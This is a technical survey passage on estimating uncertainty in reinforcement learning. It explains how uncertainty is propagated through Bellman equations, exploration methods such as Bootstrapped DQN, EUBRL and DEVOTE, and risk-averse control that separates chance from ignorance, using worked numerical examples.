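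In ordinary prediction the target is an observed outcome, such as whether a patient survived, but a bootstrapped target comes partly from the agent's own estimates. Suppose a robot has opened the same door a thousand times and always turned back. It can predict the reward for opening the door and the view behind it almost perfectly, so the members of an ensemble trained to make those predictions would agree. But the robot has never gone down the corridor beyond, and the value of opening the door depends on what is there. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) call uncertainty about the immediate predictions myopic uncertainty and uncertainty about long-term value value uncertainty. Here the first is low and the second is high. To estimate value uncertainty, the agent has to propagate its uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones.

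### Passing uncertainty back

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a rule for this. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The uncertainty Bellman equation has the same form, but for variances:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

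Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the reward and the next state at this one step. The sum averages the uncertainty over possible next states and actions, using the policy $\pi$ and the agent's mean estimate $\bar P$ of the transition probabilities. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. $u$ describes the agent's ignorance about the average return, whereas a distribution over returns describes the randomness of individual returns.

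Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the only unknown is a reward three steps ahead, with a variance of 1. This reward contributes 0.81 to the variance of the value estimate one step earlier, 0.66 two steps earlier and $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, three steps earlier. The robot's estimate at the door would have a standard deviation of 0.73, even though the robot knows everything about the door. If it then observed the distant reward often enough to cut the variance of 1 to 0.01, the contribution at the door would fall to 0.005 and the corridor would no longer be worth exploring for information.

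O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the equation has exactly one solution, which is never smaller than the true variance of the Q-values given the data. The proof requires that mean rewards lie in a known range and that no state recurs within an episode. A programmer can satisfy the second condition by treating the same place at different times as different states. Another condition, which Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, is that what the agent learns about one state gives it no information about another. This is harder to satisfy, because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so its errors are correlated. If two successive rewards are unknown but equal, each with a variance of 1, their undiscounted sum has a variance of 4, while adding the variances gives 2. With a neural network, the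 equation can therefore underestimate the variance as well as overestimate it.

### Why variances and not standard deviations

Many earlier methods gave the agent a bonus at each step, proportional to the standard deviation of its local estimate, and let the bonuses add up along the path. O'Donoghue and colleagues show what goes wrong with a choice between two actions. One leads to a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$, and the other to a chain of $H$ small independent rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, the uncertainty about the two totals is the same, $\sigma^2/n$. But the standard deviations along the chain add up to

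$$H\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

which is $\sqrt H$ times too large. With ten steps, the bonus for the chain is 3.2 times what it should be, and the agent must try the chain ten times as often before the two bonuses are equal. In a simulation where the single reward was the better choice, an agent with summed bonuses took much longer to settle on it than one that added variances.

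To use the equation on Atari video games, the researchers added a second output to a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns Q-values from screen images. An ordinary DQN explores by taking a random action with some small probability (ε-greedy). The modified agent instead picks the action with the highest value of $\bar Q+\beta\zeta\sqrt u$, where $\bar Q$ is its Q-value estimate, $\beta$ is a constant and $\zeta$ is drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution for each action. To estimate local uncertainty, the researchers treated the network up to its last layer as a fixed set of features and measured how unusual the current features were compared with those already seen.

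| Method | Median score, as % of a human expert's | Games above human level (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with random actions | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with summed bonuses | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty equation, one step at a time | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty equation, 150 steps at a time | 126 | 35 |

The change slowed the program by only about 10 per cent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must pass many hazards before scoring, the 150-step version eventually reached around 3,000 points, which requires getting through several rooms. O'Donoghue and colleagues say the method is "firmly in the territory of heuristic", because the games break the theorem's assumptions. The method also ignores uncertainty in the features. If a new situation produces familiar features, the agent will treat it as known, much as last-layer methods gave confident wrong answers on unfamiliar text in Ovadia and colleagues'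 tests.

### What later work corrected

The solution of the equation is only a loose upper bound. Zhou and colleagues tightened it in 2020, and Luis and colleagues then found a local term that makes it exact under their assumptions. The term corrects how the earlier equations handle random transitions. Suppose an action leads, with a known probability of one half, to a state whose value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and otherwise to a state known to be worth 0. With no discount, the action is worth either 0 or 5, so its true variance is 6.25. The variance at the uncertain state is 25, and the earlier equations average it with the zero for the other state to give 12.5, twice the true figure. Because the known probability halves the effect of the unknown value, it should divide the variance by four rather than two.

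The corrected local term is

$$u_{\text{local}}=w-g$$

where $w$ is the term of Zhou and colleagues and $g$ is a gap that is never negative. To compute $g$, one takes the variance of the next state's value due to chance under each plausible model, averages it, and subtracts the same variance calculated with mean values. In the example, the chance variance is 25 if the uncertain state is worth 10 and 0 if it is worth nothing, an average of 12.5. With the mean value of 5 it is 6.25. The gap is therefore 6.25. Since the agent knows the transition probabilities, $w$ is zero and the local term is −6.25, which brings 12.5 down to the correct 6.25. The gap disappears when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. In the researchers' own example, which has two unknown probabilities, the older bound gives 21.3 where the true variance is 15.7. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values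 for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the corresponding equation for Q-values.

When a local term is negative, a neural network's approximation errors can make the total variance negative. Luis and colleagues therefore usually replace negative terms with zero, which makes the result an upper bound again, though a tighter one than the older bound. Their agent keeps an ensemble of learned dynamics models, estimates Q-values under each, and trains another network to solve the equation. On a pendulum task with noise and rare rewards, it learned somewhat faster than with the older bound. However, an agent that averaged its ensemble and ignored the disagreement was also a strong competitor, and the researchers do not make broad claims from these tests.

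### Why random actions fail

Researchers often study exploration with a task called DeepSea, a grid with $L$ rows and $L$ columns. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, choosing left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/L$. The only positive reward, worth 1, is in the bottom-right corner, and the agent has to go right at every step to reach it.

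An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-L}$. With 20 rows it needs about a million episodes on average to see the reward once, and with 50 rows about $10^{15}$. An agent that learns from its early failures does even worse, because it has learned only that moving right lowers its reward.

Now suppose the agent remembers what it has tried and plans a route to an untried move. It can reach only $L(L+1)/2$ cells, with two moves in each, and every episode tests at least one new move. It therefore needs at most $L(L+1)$ episodes, which is 420 for 20 rows and 2,550 for 50. It needs so few because it follows its planned route for the whole episode. To test the last move on the right-hand route, the agent must make all the earlier ones in the same episode, and a random deviation at any step would prevent the test.

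### Following one guess for a whole episode

Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced Bootstrapped DQN in 2016. Its agent commits to one policy for a whole episode without making an explicit plan. Lockwood and Si describe a shared network that feeds several output heads, ten in the original version, each of which estimates the Q-values separately. "Bootstrapped" here refers to resampling. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end. Suppose only one head in ten overestimates the right-hand route enough to take it. The agent then reaches the corner in one episode out of ten, on average. If it picked a new head at random at every step, it would need to pick that head 20 times in a row, which has probability $10^{-20}$.

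Monte Carlo dropout might seem a cheaper source of guesses, since each mask gives a different Q-function. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that with a fixed dropout rate the spread does not shrink when the agent sees the same data again. They prove that duplicating every example in a dataset leaves the spread unchanged. Take a model with a single weight $w$ as its output, and let dropout set it to zero half the time. If every observation equals 1, training minimises

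$$\tfrac12(1-0)^2+\tfrac12(1-w)^2$$

for each observation, so $w=1$ however many there are. Repeated passes return 0 half the time and 1 half the time, a variance of 0.25 after one observation and after a million. Bayes' rule, with prior and noise variances of 1, gives $1/(1+n)$ after $n$ observations, which is 0.5 after one and 0.001 after 999. Osband and colleagues concede that their theorem is "somewhat contrived", since real data are rarely exact copies. But exploration depends on the agent's losing interest in what it has already tried, and with dropout at a fixed rate it may never do so.

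One reply is to tune the dropout rate on held-out data, or to learn it together with the weights. Let $p$ be the rate in the one-weight model. The $n$ observations add $np/2$ to the Bayesian training objective, which also subtracts the entropy of the mask. This entropy does not grow with $n$. If we ignore the remaining effect of the prior, the best rate is $1/(1+e^{n/2})$, which is 0.38 after one observation and 0.007 after ten. The spread now shrinks with data, but in this toy model it shrinks too fast, since the exact variance is still 0.09 after ten observations.

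Another option is to add an ensemble. Lockwood and Si list a 2022 method by Hiraoka and colleagues that combines dropout with several value networks, as Kahn and colleagues had done to predict collisions. The total variance is the disagreement between the networks plus the average spread within each. More data can reduce the disagreement, but the spread within each network remains if the dropout rate is fixed.

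### Random priors

Ensembles have their own weakness when rewards are rare. Before the agent finds any reward, every member learns from targets close to zero, so all of them may come to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Luis and colleagues suspect that this can make a policy settle too early, and that larger ensembles don't necessarily prevent it.

Randomised prior functions help keep the members' predictions different in unvisited states. Each member's prediction is the sum of a trained network $f$ and a second network $g$ whose random weights stay fixed. Training adjusts $f$ so that $f + g$ matches the targets. Suppose two members have priors of +2 and −1 in a visited state and +3 and −2 in an unvisited one, and the target in the visited state is 0. Their trained networks learn −2 and +1 there, so both members predict 0. If these corrections don't extend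 to the unvisited state, the members still predict +3 and −2 there, and an agent that follows the first member will visit it. If the corrections carry over in full, the predictions become +1 and −1, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 2 even though the agent has never visited the state. The method therefore depends on how far the trained network generalises compared with how quickly the prior varies between states.

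Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and colleagues proposed in 2023, generalize these ideas. The network receives an extra input $z$, drawn at random, and each value of $z$ selects one plausible function. If $z$ is an integer from 1 to 10 that selects one of ten separate networks, the result is an ordinary ensemble. If $z$ is a vector, a single network can represent many more functions. As in bootstrapped DQN, the agent can keep one $z$ for a whole episode.

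### Sampling or optimism

Bootstrapped DQN approximates posterior sampling (Thompson sampling), in which the agent draws one model or value function from its posterior, acts as if it were true, updates the posterior and draws again. An optimistic agent instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second has an estimated value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a multiple of two, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the optimistic agent takes the second action every time until its standard deviation has fallen enough. If the two values are independent and normally distributed, an agent using posterior sampling takes the second action in about 16 per cent of draws, which is the probability that the second action is better.

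How often an agent draws a value function can matter more than which exploration principle it follows. Suppose that in every cell of DeepSea, moving left is known to be worth 0, while the value of moving right has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 because the reward in the corner is unknown. This ignores the small penalty for moving right. An optimistic agent goes right at every step. An agent that draws one value function per episode goes right all the way half the time. An agent that draws a new one at each step has an even chance of going right each time, so with 20 rows its chance of reaching the corner is about one in a million, the same as for random actions. A correct variance for each action is therefore not enough to make an agent keep exploring in one direction over many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues' Atari agent draws anew at each step.

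Theorists have objected to optimism because estimates that are optimistic in every state can add up to an absurdly high total, as in the chain with summed bonuses. Posterior sampling avoids this, since a single draw is unlikely to be high in every state. For some years it also tended to do better in experiments. But in DeepSea, Luis and colleagues found that every optimistic method they tried learned faster than posterior sampling. Their own method also had the lowest total loss in a maze of seven rooms. They attribute such results to better variance estimates, which remove much of the exaggeration that had made optimistic methods perform worse.

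### A guarantee for small worlds

The strongest recent guarantees for optimism concern environments with few enough states to list in a table. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, change the way an agent combines reward and uncertainty. The usual optimistic reward is the estimate $r$ plus a bonus. Ma and Lee use a weighted average,

$$r_{\text{guided}}=(1-P)\,r+P\,E,\qquad P=\frac{E}{E_{\max}}$$

where $E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about this state and action and $E_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. When the agent knows little, $P$ is near 1 and it mostly ignores its reward estimate, which is unreliable at that stage. Let $E_{\max}$ be 1 and $E$ be 0.9, and suppose a single lucky trial has produced a reward estimate of 0.8 where the true average is 0. The guided reward is 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a correct estimate. With an added bonus the figures would be 1.7 and 0.9, so the error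 would have ten times the effect. After many visits $E$ falls to, say, 0.1, and the guided reward follows the estimate closely.

Ma and Lee measure the cost of learning by regret. At each step this is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's current one, and total regret is the sum over all steps. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount $\gamma$, they prove that with high probability the regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

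$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}+\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows with the square root of time, so in four times as many steps it only doubles, and the average loss per step halves. No algorithm can improve on this term by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The second term does not grow, and the first dominates once $T$ reaches about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions and a discount of 0.99, that is 400 million steps. The researchers also bound the number of steps on which the agent is noticeably worse than optimal. They believe theirs is the first such bound of nearly the best possible size for an agent that learns only from its own continuing experience.

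The guarantee depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two slot machines with a prior concentrated on the wrong values, so $E$ is small from the start. With high probability, their agent keeps playing the worse machine indefinitely. A second failure can occur with a common prior that has the agent estimate the noise in the rewards from the data. In a deterministic environment, the estimated noise can drop to zero before the agent has explored enough, and the uncertainty drops with it.

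On a small noisy chain, the method clearly beat posterior sampling, with an average return of 3,473 against 3,158. But an older optimistic method reached 3,465, and the difference between that and the new method's return was smaller than the standard error. The advantage was larger on harder tasks. On a version of DeepSea with random rewards and transitions, a variant with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run. Posterior sampling scaled poorly even on the deterministic version, perhaps because the agent drew new models so often that it kept exploring even when it had nearly finished learning. The method solves its model exactly by repeated sweeps over a table of states, and Ma and Lee leave extending it to neural networks for later work.

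### An artificial reward with a known answer

Zanger and colleagues, who do use neural networks, estimate value uncertainty without training an ensemble. Their starting point is random network distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy is good on familiar inputs and poor on new ones, so its error indicates novelty, but only at the current step. To include later steps, they turn the random network $g$ into the solution of an artificial reinforcement learning problem with the reward

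$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

Under the policy in question, the value function for this reward is $g$, because the discounted next value cancels at each step. A second network $u$ learns the value function for this artificial reward from bootstrapped targets. It can recover $g$ where the data cover everything the policy would do, but elsewhere the two differ, and their squared difference is the uncertainty estimate.

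Suppose the policy takes an action that is not in the data, and $u$ is off by 1 there. One step earlier, the target for $u$ is $g(s,a)-0.9\,g(s',a')+0.9\,u(s',a')$, which is off by 0.9. The error is 0.81 two steps earlier and 0.73 three steps earlier. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, the same as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. Ordinary training therefore discounts variance without a separate network for uncertainty.

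Zanger and colleagues prove that the squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions, under the idealised assumption that the networks have infinite width. Their networks also take a description of the policy as an input, so one pair of networks can estimate the uncertainty of many policies. In their main test, agents had to learn a set of grid-world tasks from recorded data and refuse those they could not perform. The method did about as well as large ensembles and needed much less computation. This is good evidence for the estimate, but the agents didn't collect their own data, so the test doesn't show how well the method would guide exploration.

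### Three failures in deep networks

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, by Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), examines why these ideas have worked unevenly with neural networks. It identifies failures in how a network estimates uncertainty, passes it back in time, and keeps learning as it changes. The paper's algorithm, DEVOTE, combines remedies for all three.

The failure in estimation comes from the random prior. Researchers usually use an untrained ReLU network for $g$, which is close to a straight line over the range of typical inputs. When the trained network cancels a straight line at two clusters of data, it also cancels it in the gap between them, so the uncertainty there vanishes. DEVOTE replaces the ReLU prior with a sum of 1,024 cosine waves of random frequency and phase. This approximates a random function in which the correlation between two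 inputs at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. The length scale $\ell$ sets the distance over which one observation should reduce uncertainty. The correlation is 0.61 at distance $\ell$ and only 0.01 at $3\ell$.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets, leaving the middle third of one input's values out of training. They measured how well the uncertainty separated familiar inputs from left-out inputs that were predicted poorly, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The new cosine prior scored 0.84 on average, the ReLU prior 0.75 and an ensemble with resampling 0.73. But the ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the errors more closely, with a correlation of 0.30 against 0.18 for the cosine prior. The cosine prior is thus better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is mainly what exploration needs, but worse at indicating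 how wrong a prediction is.

The failure in propagation appears when a network with a prior learns from bootstrapped targets. Since the prediction is $f+g$, training $f$ in the usual way is the same as training it on the reward

$$r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z)$$

The extra terms are the negative of Zanger and colleagues' artificial reward. Zanger and colleagues train a separate network on this quantity alone. Here it mixes with the real reward as random noise, and bootstrapping carries the noise into every earlier estimate. DEVOTE keeps the two apart by splitting the value function into parts with separate targets, a scheme the researchers call temporal uncertainty difference learning:

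| Part | Purpose | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Base network $b$ | value of the task | $r+\gamma\,b(s',a')$ |
| Corrector $c$ | cancels the prior on visited states | $-g(s,a,z)$ |
| Residual network $q$ | passes uncancelled prior back in time | $\gamma\,(g+c+q)(s',a',z)$ |

$g+c$ is close to zero in states the agent knows well but not in new ones, and $q$ carries a discounted share of this value back to earlier states. The researchers tested this by freezing a policy that balances a pole on a cart and comparing the estimates with returns from actual runs. Separate targets gave more accurate values than joint training, and the resulting uncertainty was low in states the policy often visits and high elsewhere. On a simulated running robot, the uncertainty improved only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

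For exploration, DEVOTE also passes back the absolute value $|g+c|$, so that positive and negative leftovers cannot cancel. This improved exploration, but it adds magnitudes along the path, as the older bonuses added standard deviations. If ten states ahead have independent leftovers of one unit each, the magnitudes add up to ten units without discounting, while the standard deviation of their sum is only 3.2. The result is better read as a measure of reachable novelty than of uncertainty about value.

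The third failure is a loss of plasticity, the ability of a network to keep learning. An exploring agent's learning target keeps changing, because whatever it discovers stops being novel and it must look elsewhere. After long training on a changing target, many units in a network hardly respond to any input. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets. Every 250,000 steps, it moves the weights of the residual network and the exploring policy halfway towards a fresh random setting. It leaves the base network alone so that the agent does not forget the task. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent with resets had spread into the second corridor after 500,000 steps, while one without them stayed in the part it already knew. Moderate resets removed nearly all the unresponsive units, but the agent still explored too little, so those units are not the whole explanation.

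### How well the remedies work together

DEVOTE trains two policies. One maximises the base value. The other maximises the base value plus the novelty within reach, and it collects all the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four alternatives: random variation in the actions, random network distillation, posterior sampling with randomised priors, and a method that takes its bonus from a learned dynamics model. They ran each method five times on each task.

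Three tasks offered no reward and measured only how much of the environment the agent visited. DEVOTE covered more than every alternative in a spiral maze and on a simulated running robot, and matched the best of them in a DeepSea grid with 50 rows. Posterior sampling did well in the maze but gained little elsewhere. In the other two tasks, an agent that pursues easy rewards gets stuck. A four-legged robot earns points for moving towards a goal that lies behind a wall, and a robot arm earns points for lifting a cube that it must also carry to a distant spot. DEVOTE had the highest return in both. Random network distillation was the only alternative that also solved the wall task, but with the arm it reached fewer cube positions than plain random variation.

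The researchers then removed the remedies one at a time. Without separate targets, the agent covered less of the environment in all three reward-free tasks. The importance of the others depended on the task. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, and the cosine prior mattered more for the running robot. The choice of prior made little difference in DeepSea, because the agent receives each cell as a separate code and almost any random function gives different cells different outputs.

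This pattern supports the diagnosis of three distinct failures, but the comparison with other methods is probably biased towards DEVOTE. The researchers chose DEVOTE's length scale separately for each task from four candidates, based on how well the agent explored in preliminary runs, while the alternatives shared one set of general settings. The best length scale was 1 in the maze and 7.5 for the running robot. Someone with a new task would have to find it by trial, which uses up some of the experience that good exploration is meant to save. None of the five tasks uses camera images. The distance between two images is a poor guide to how similar the situations are, and the researchers expect that their prior would need a learned representation to work with images.

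## Should a cautious agent avoid chance, ignorance or both?

An exploring agent seeks out actions whose value it doesn't know. Where a mistake can hurt someone, a designer may want the agent to avoid those actions, and also to avoid actions whose results vary by chance. These two kinds of caution need different estimates and have different justifications.

### Avoiding chance

An ordinary Q-function gives only the average return of an action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, $Z(s,a)$, whose mean is $Q(s,a)$. In a common version, the network has many outputs for each action, and each output learns one quantile. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that a fraction $\tau$ of returns fall below. The training loss is $1-\tau$ per unit of error when the estimate is too high and $\tau$ per unit when it is too low. At $\tau=0.1$, overestimates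 are penalized nine times as heavily as underestimates, which pushes the output down until only a tenth of returns fall below it. The targets are bootstrapped, as for Q-values.

With the whole distribution, an agent can maximise the average of its worst outcomes instead of the overall average. This quantity is the conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

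Here $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile at level $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes included. With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives the ordinary mean.

Suppose a truck approaches a junction where buildings hide the crossing traffic. Crossing fast earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10, for a collision, with probability 0.1. Crossing slowly always earns 7.5. Crossing fast has the higher mean, 8, but with $\alpha=0.5$ its value is (0.1 × −10 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 6. The agent therefore crosses slowly, as it does for any $\alpha$ below 0.8.

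Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained agents on a problem of this kind in a traffic simulator, where the other cars ignored the truck. In sparse traffic, the agent that maximised the mean collided in 10.8 per cent of test runs and took 15.8 seconds to cross, while the agent with $\alpha=0.5$ collided in 0.1 per cent and took 24.0 seconds. In one example they examined, both agents' distributions included the possible collision, so the difference came from how much weight each agent gave it.

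A designer can't simply lower $\alpha$ after training, because the learned distribution describes returns under the old policy. Suppose an agent can stop and receive 0, or continue to a second choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 4 or −1 with equal probability. An agent trained on the mean takes the gamble, so its distribution for continuing contains 4 and −1. If a controller then applies $\alpha=0.5$ to this distribution, it values continuing at −1 and stops, even though it could have continued and taken the sure 1. Hoel and colleagues make this point with a similar example and conclude that each $\alpha$ requires new training.

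### What a return distribution leaves out

A learned return distribution describes chance only where the agent has enough data. After a single observed return of 8, the best fit for every quantile is 8. The distribution has no spread, and the conditional value at risk is 8 for every $\alpha$, although the agent knows almost nothing about the action. Where there are no data, the network extrapolates, and the predicted spread could be wide or narrow.

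Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose separating the two uncertainties by sampling several plausible networks. They measure chance by averaging each quantile over the networks and taking the variance of these averages. They measure ignorance by taking the variance of each quantile across the networks and averaging these variances over the quantiles. The two measures add up to the total variance.

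Suppose two equally plausible networks each predict two quantiles, −1 and 1 in the first and −3 and 3 in the second. The averaged quantiles are −2 and 2, so chance accounts for a variance of 4. The networks differ by 2 at each quantile, so ignorance accounts for a variance of 1. The variance within a single network is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, which averages 5. Measuring chance by one network's variance therefore overstates it on average, as Clements and colleagues prove in general.

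Other ways of splitting the variance give different answers. The law of total variance, which Depeweg and colleagues use, assigns all 5 to chance because both networks predict the same average return. Hoel and colleagues' later method estimates chance as 4 and ignorance as 0, which leaves 1 out of both estimates. The networks' predictions differ only in how risky the action is. Whether that difference counts as ignorance depends on the formula, so a penalty on ignorance may not include it.

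### Is ignorance worth avoiding?

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments and expects each to harm 10 per cent of patients. The doctor's belief about the familiar treatment's harm rate is a Beta(100, 900) distribution, roughly the evidence of 1,000 patients of whom 100 suffered harm. The belief about the unfamiliar treatment is Beta(1, 9), roughly the evidence of ten patients of whom one suffered harm. If there is only one patient to treat, and only harm to that patient matters, the treatments are equal, because the 10 per cent already averages over all the harm rates that the doctor considers possible. The same reasoning is an objection to controllers, such as that of Lütjens and colleagues, that penalize the variance of a collision probability as well as its mean.

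The treatments differ if the doctor must give one of them to 1,000 patients. With $n$ patients and an unknown harm rate $p$, the variance of the total number of harms is

$$n\,\mathbb E[p(1-p)]+n^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance. The second grows with $n^2$ because every patient faces the same unknown rate.

| Total harms among 1,000 patients | Familiar treatment | Unfamiliar treatment |
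|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 100 | 100 |
| Variance from chance | 90 | 82 |
| Variance from ignorance | 90 | 8,182 |
| Standard deviation | 13 | 91 |
| Average in the worst tenth of cases | about 124 | about 304 |

Even this larger spread matters only if high totals of harm are disproportionately worse than low ones. For example, a hospital might have enough intensive-care beds for 150 harmed patients. The unfamiliar treatment has a 23 per cent chance of a harm rate above 15 per cent, which would exceed that capacity, while the familiar one has a negligible chance. A company that installs one policy in a thousand robots is in a similar position, because every robot repeats the same mistake.

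The chance to learn is a reason to prefer the unfamiliar treatment. Suppose the hospital gives it to 20 patients and switches to the familiar treatment if more than one is harmed. The trial adds no expected harm, since the initial estimate of risk is 10 per cent for both treatments, and the expected total number of patients harmed falls from 100 to about 72. Depeweg and colleagues show that when uncertainty is measured with entropy, the epistemic part of a prediction's uncertainty equals the expected information that the outcome would give about the model. A cautious agent therefore avoids the same quantity that an exploring agent seeks. Avoiding it makes more sense when there are no later decisions to improve, or when a trial could do unacceptable harm.

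A penalty may also protect against a misspecified model. One more harmed patient would raise the estimate for the unfamiliar treatment from 10 to 18 per cent, but the estimate for the familiar one only to 10.1 per cent. Errors in the prior or the records therefore matter much more for the unfamiliar treatment. These errors could make its estimate too high or too low, but an agent that chooses the lowest predicted harm among many options tends to pick one whose harm it underestimates.

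Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds with the same average, would justify a penalty even for one patient. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes an agent that averages over chance but is risk-averse about which model of the environment is true. If we average only the worst tenth of the harm rates, a measure called conditional value at risk, we get about 12 per cent for the familiar treatment and about 30 per cent for the unfamiliar one.

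Queeney and Benosman prove that their approach is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a set of alternative beliefs about the environment. If only the worst tenth of models counts, these alternatives can give any model up to ten times its original probability. Designers therefore have a reason to use the penalty if they think the original belief could be wrong by that much, but if they trust the belief, using the penalty is only a matter of preference.

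### Testing separate penalties

Depeweg and colleagues tested separate penalties by learning a dynamics model from the records of an already running controller, then searching for a policy with low predicted cost. To the predicted cost they added

$$\sum_t\sqrt{\beta^2\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb E[c_t\mid w]\big)+\kappa^2\,\mathbb E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(c_t\mid w)\big]}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $w$ is a setting of the model's weights, and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set the penalties for ignorance and chance. To estimate the two variances, they drew several settings of the weights and ran several rollouts with each.

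On an industrial plant simulator, the policy with no penalty had a high true cost, and the model predicted that cost badly. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between true cost and accurate prediction, and adding a penalty for chance made that trade-off worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies had a strong penalty for chance, which makes sense because turbulence strongly affects cost there. If the belief about the weights had been right, the policy with the lowest predicted cost would also have had the lowest true cost on average. The benefit of penalising ignorance in the industrial plant therefore suggests that the model was misspecified.

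The result depends on how well a method separates the two uncertainties. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a model of the same type, trained with Bayes by Backprop, could reproduce its training data well but separate the uncertainties inaccurately. Depeweg and colleagues had used a different training method, and found that it separated them similarly to a slow but accurate sampling method.

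Avoiding ignorance can also reduce an agent's reward without making it safer. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) trained an ensemble of dynamics models to balance a pole on a cart, after removing all data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. A planner that penalised disagreement between the models spent less time at the missing angles but earned less reward. Leaning to that side is no more dangerous than leaning to the other, so the test shows only that a penalty can keep an agent near its data. Radic Webster and Flach also acknowledge that their measure of disagreement partly reflects chance as well as ignorance.

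Clements and colleagues penalised chance and used ignorance for exploration. In their small grid world, a path along a cliff returned 4.8 on average, but at each step on the ledge a gust had a 5 per cent probability of knocking the agent off. A safe path always returned 4. The agent subtracted half the standard deviation due to chance from each action's value, which makes the safe path better if the cliff path's standard deviation is above 1.6. Over 30 training runs, agents with this penalty learned to take the safe path. An agent that used one network's spread to measure chance overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often.

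Hoel and colleagues' ensemble quantile networks put a limit on each kind of uncertainty. They train ten networks with random priors, each of which learns a full return distribution. If either standard deviation is above its limit, the truck stops before the junction if it still can. In dense traffic, the results were as follows:

| Limit on chance | Limit on ignorance | Collisions | Crossing time |
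|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding a limit on ignorance eliminated the remaining collisions and made the crossing less than 2 seconds slower, while a stricter limit on chance made it about 24 seconds slower. This is the clearest evidence here that estimating chance and ignorance separately can improve decisions. However, the evidence rests on about three collisions per 1,000 runs, and the researchers do not report choosing the limits on separate test runs.

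A simpler ensemble, which measured only ignorance, was also tested with cars travelling at up to 25 metres per second instead of the 15 used in training. Without a limit on ignorance, collisions increased significantly. A strict limit reduced them to almost none, but more runs timed out with the truck still waiting.

### Four criteria for the estimates

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set four criteria for uncertainty estimates and compared four methods on three simple control tasks. Besides dropout and ensembles, they tested deep kernel learning, which applies a Gaussian process to features from a neural network. They also tested an evidential network, which estimates how dense the training data are near a state and treats this density as an amount of evidence. Their summary is:

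| Criterion | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance beats sampling from chance in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance beats sampling from chance in testing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

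Posterior sampling means sampling from the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. To sample from chance, an agent draws a random return for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Deep kernel learning fails the second and fourth criteria because it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

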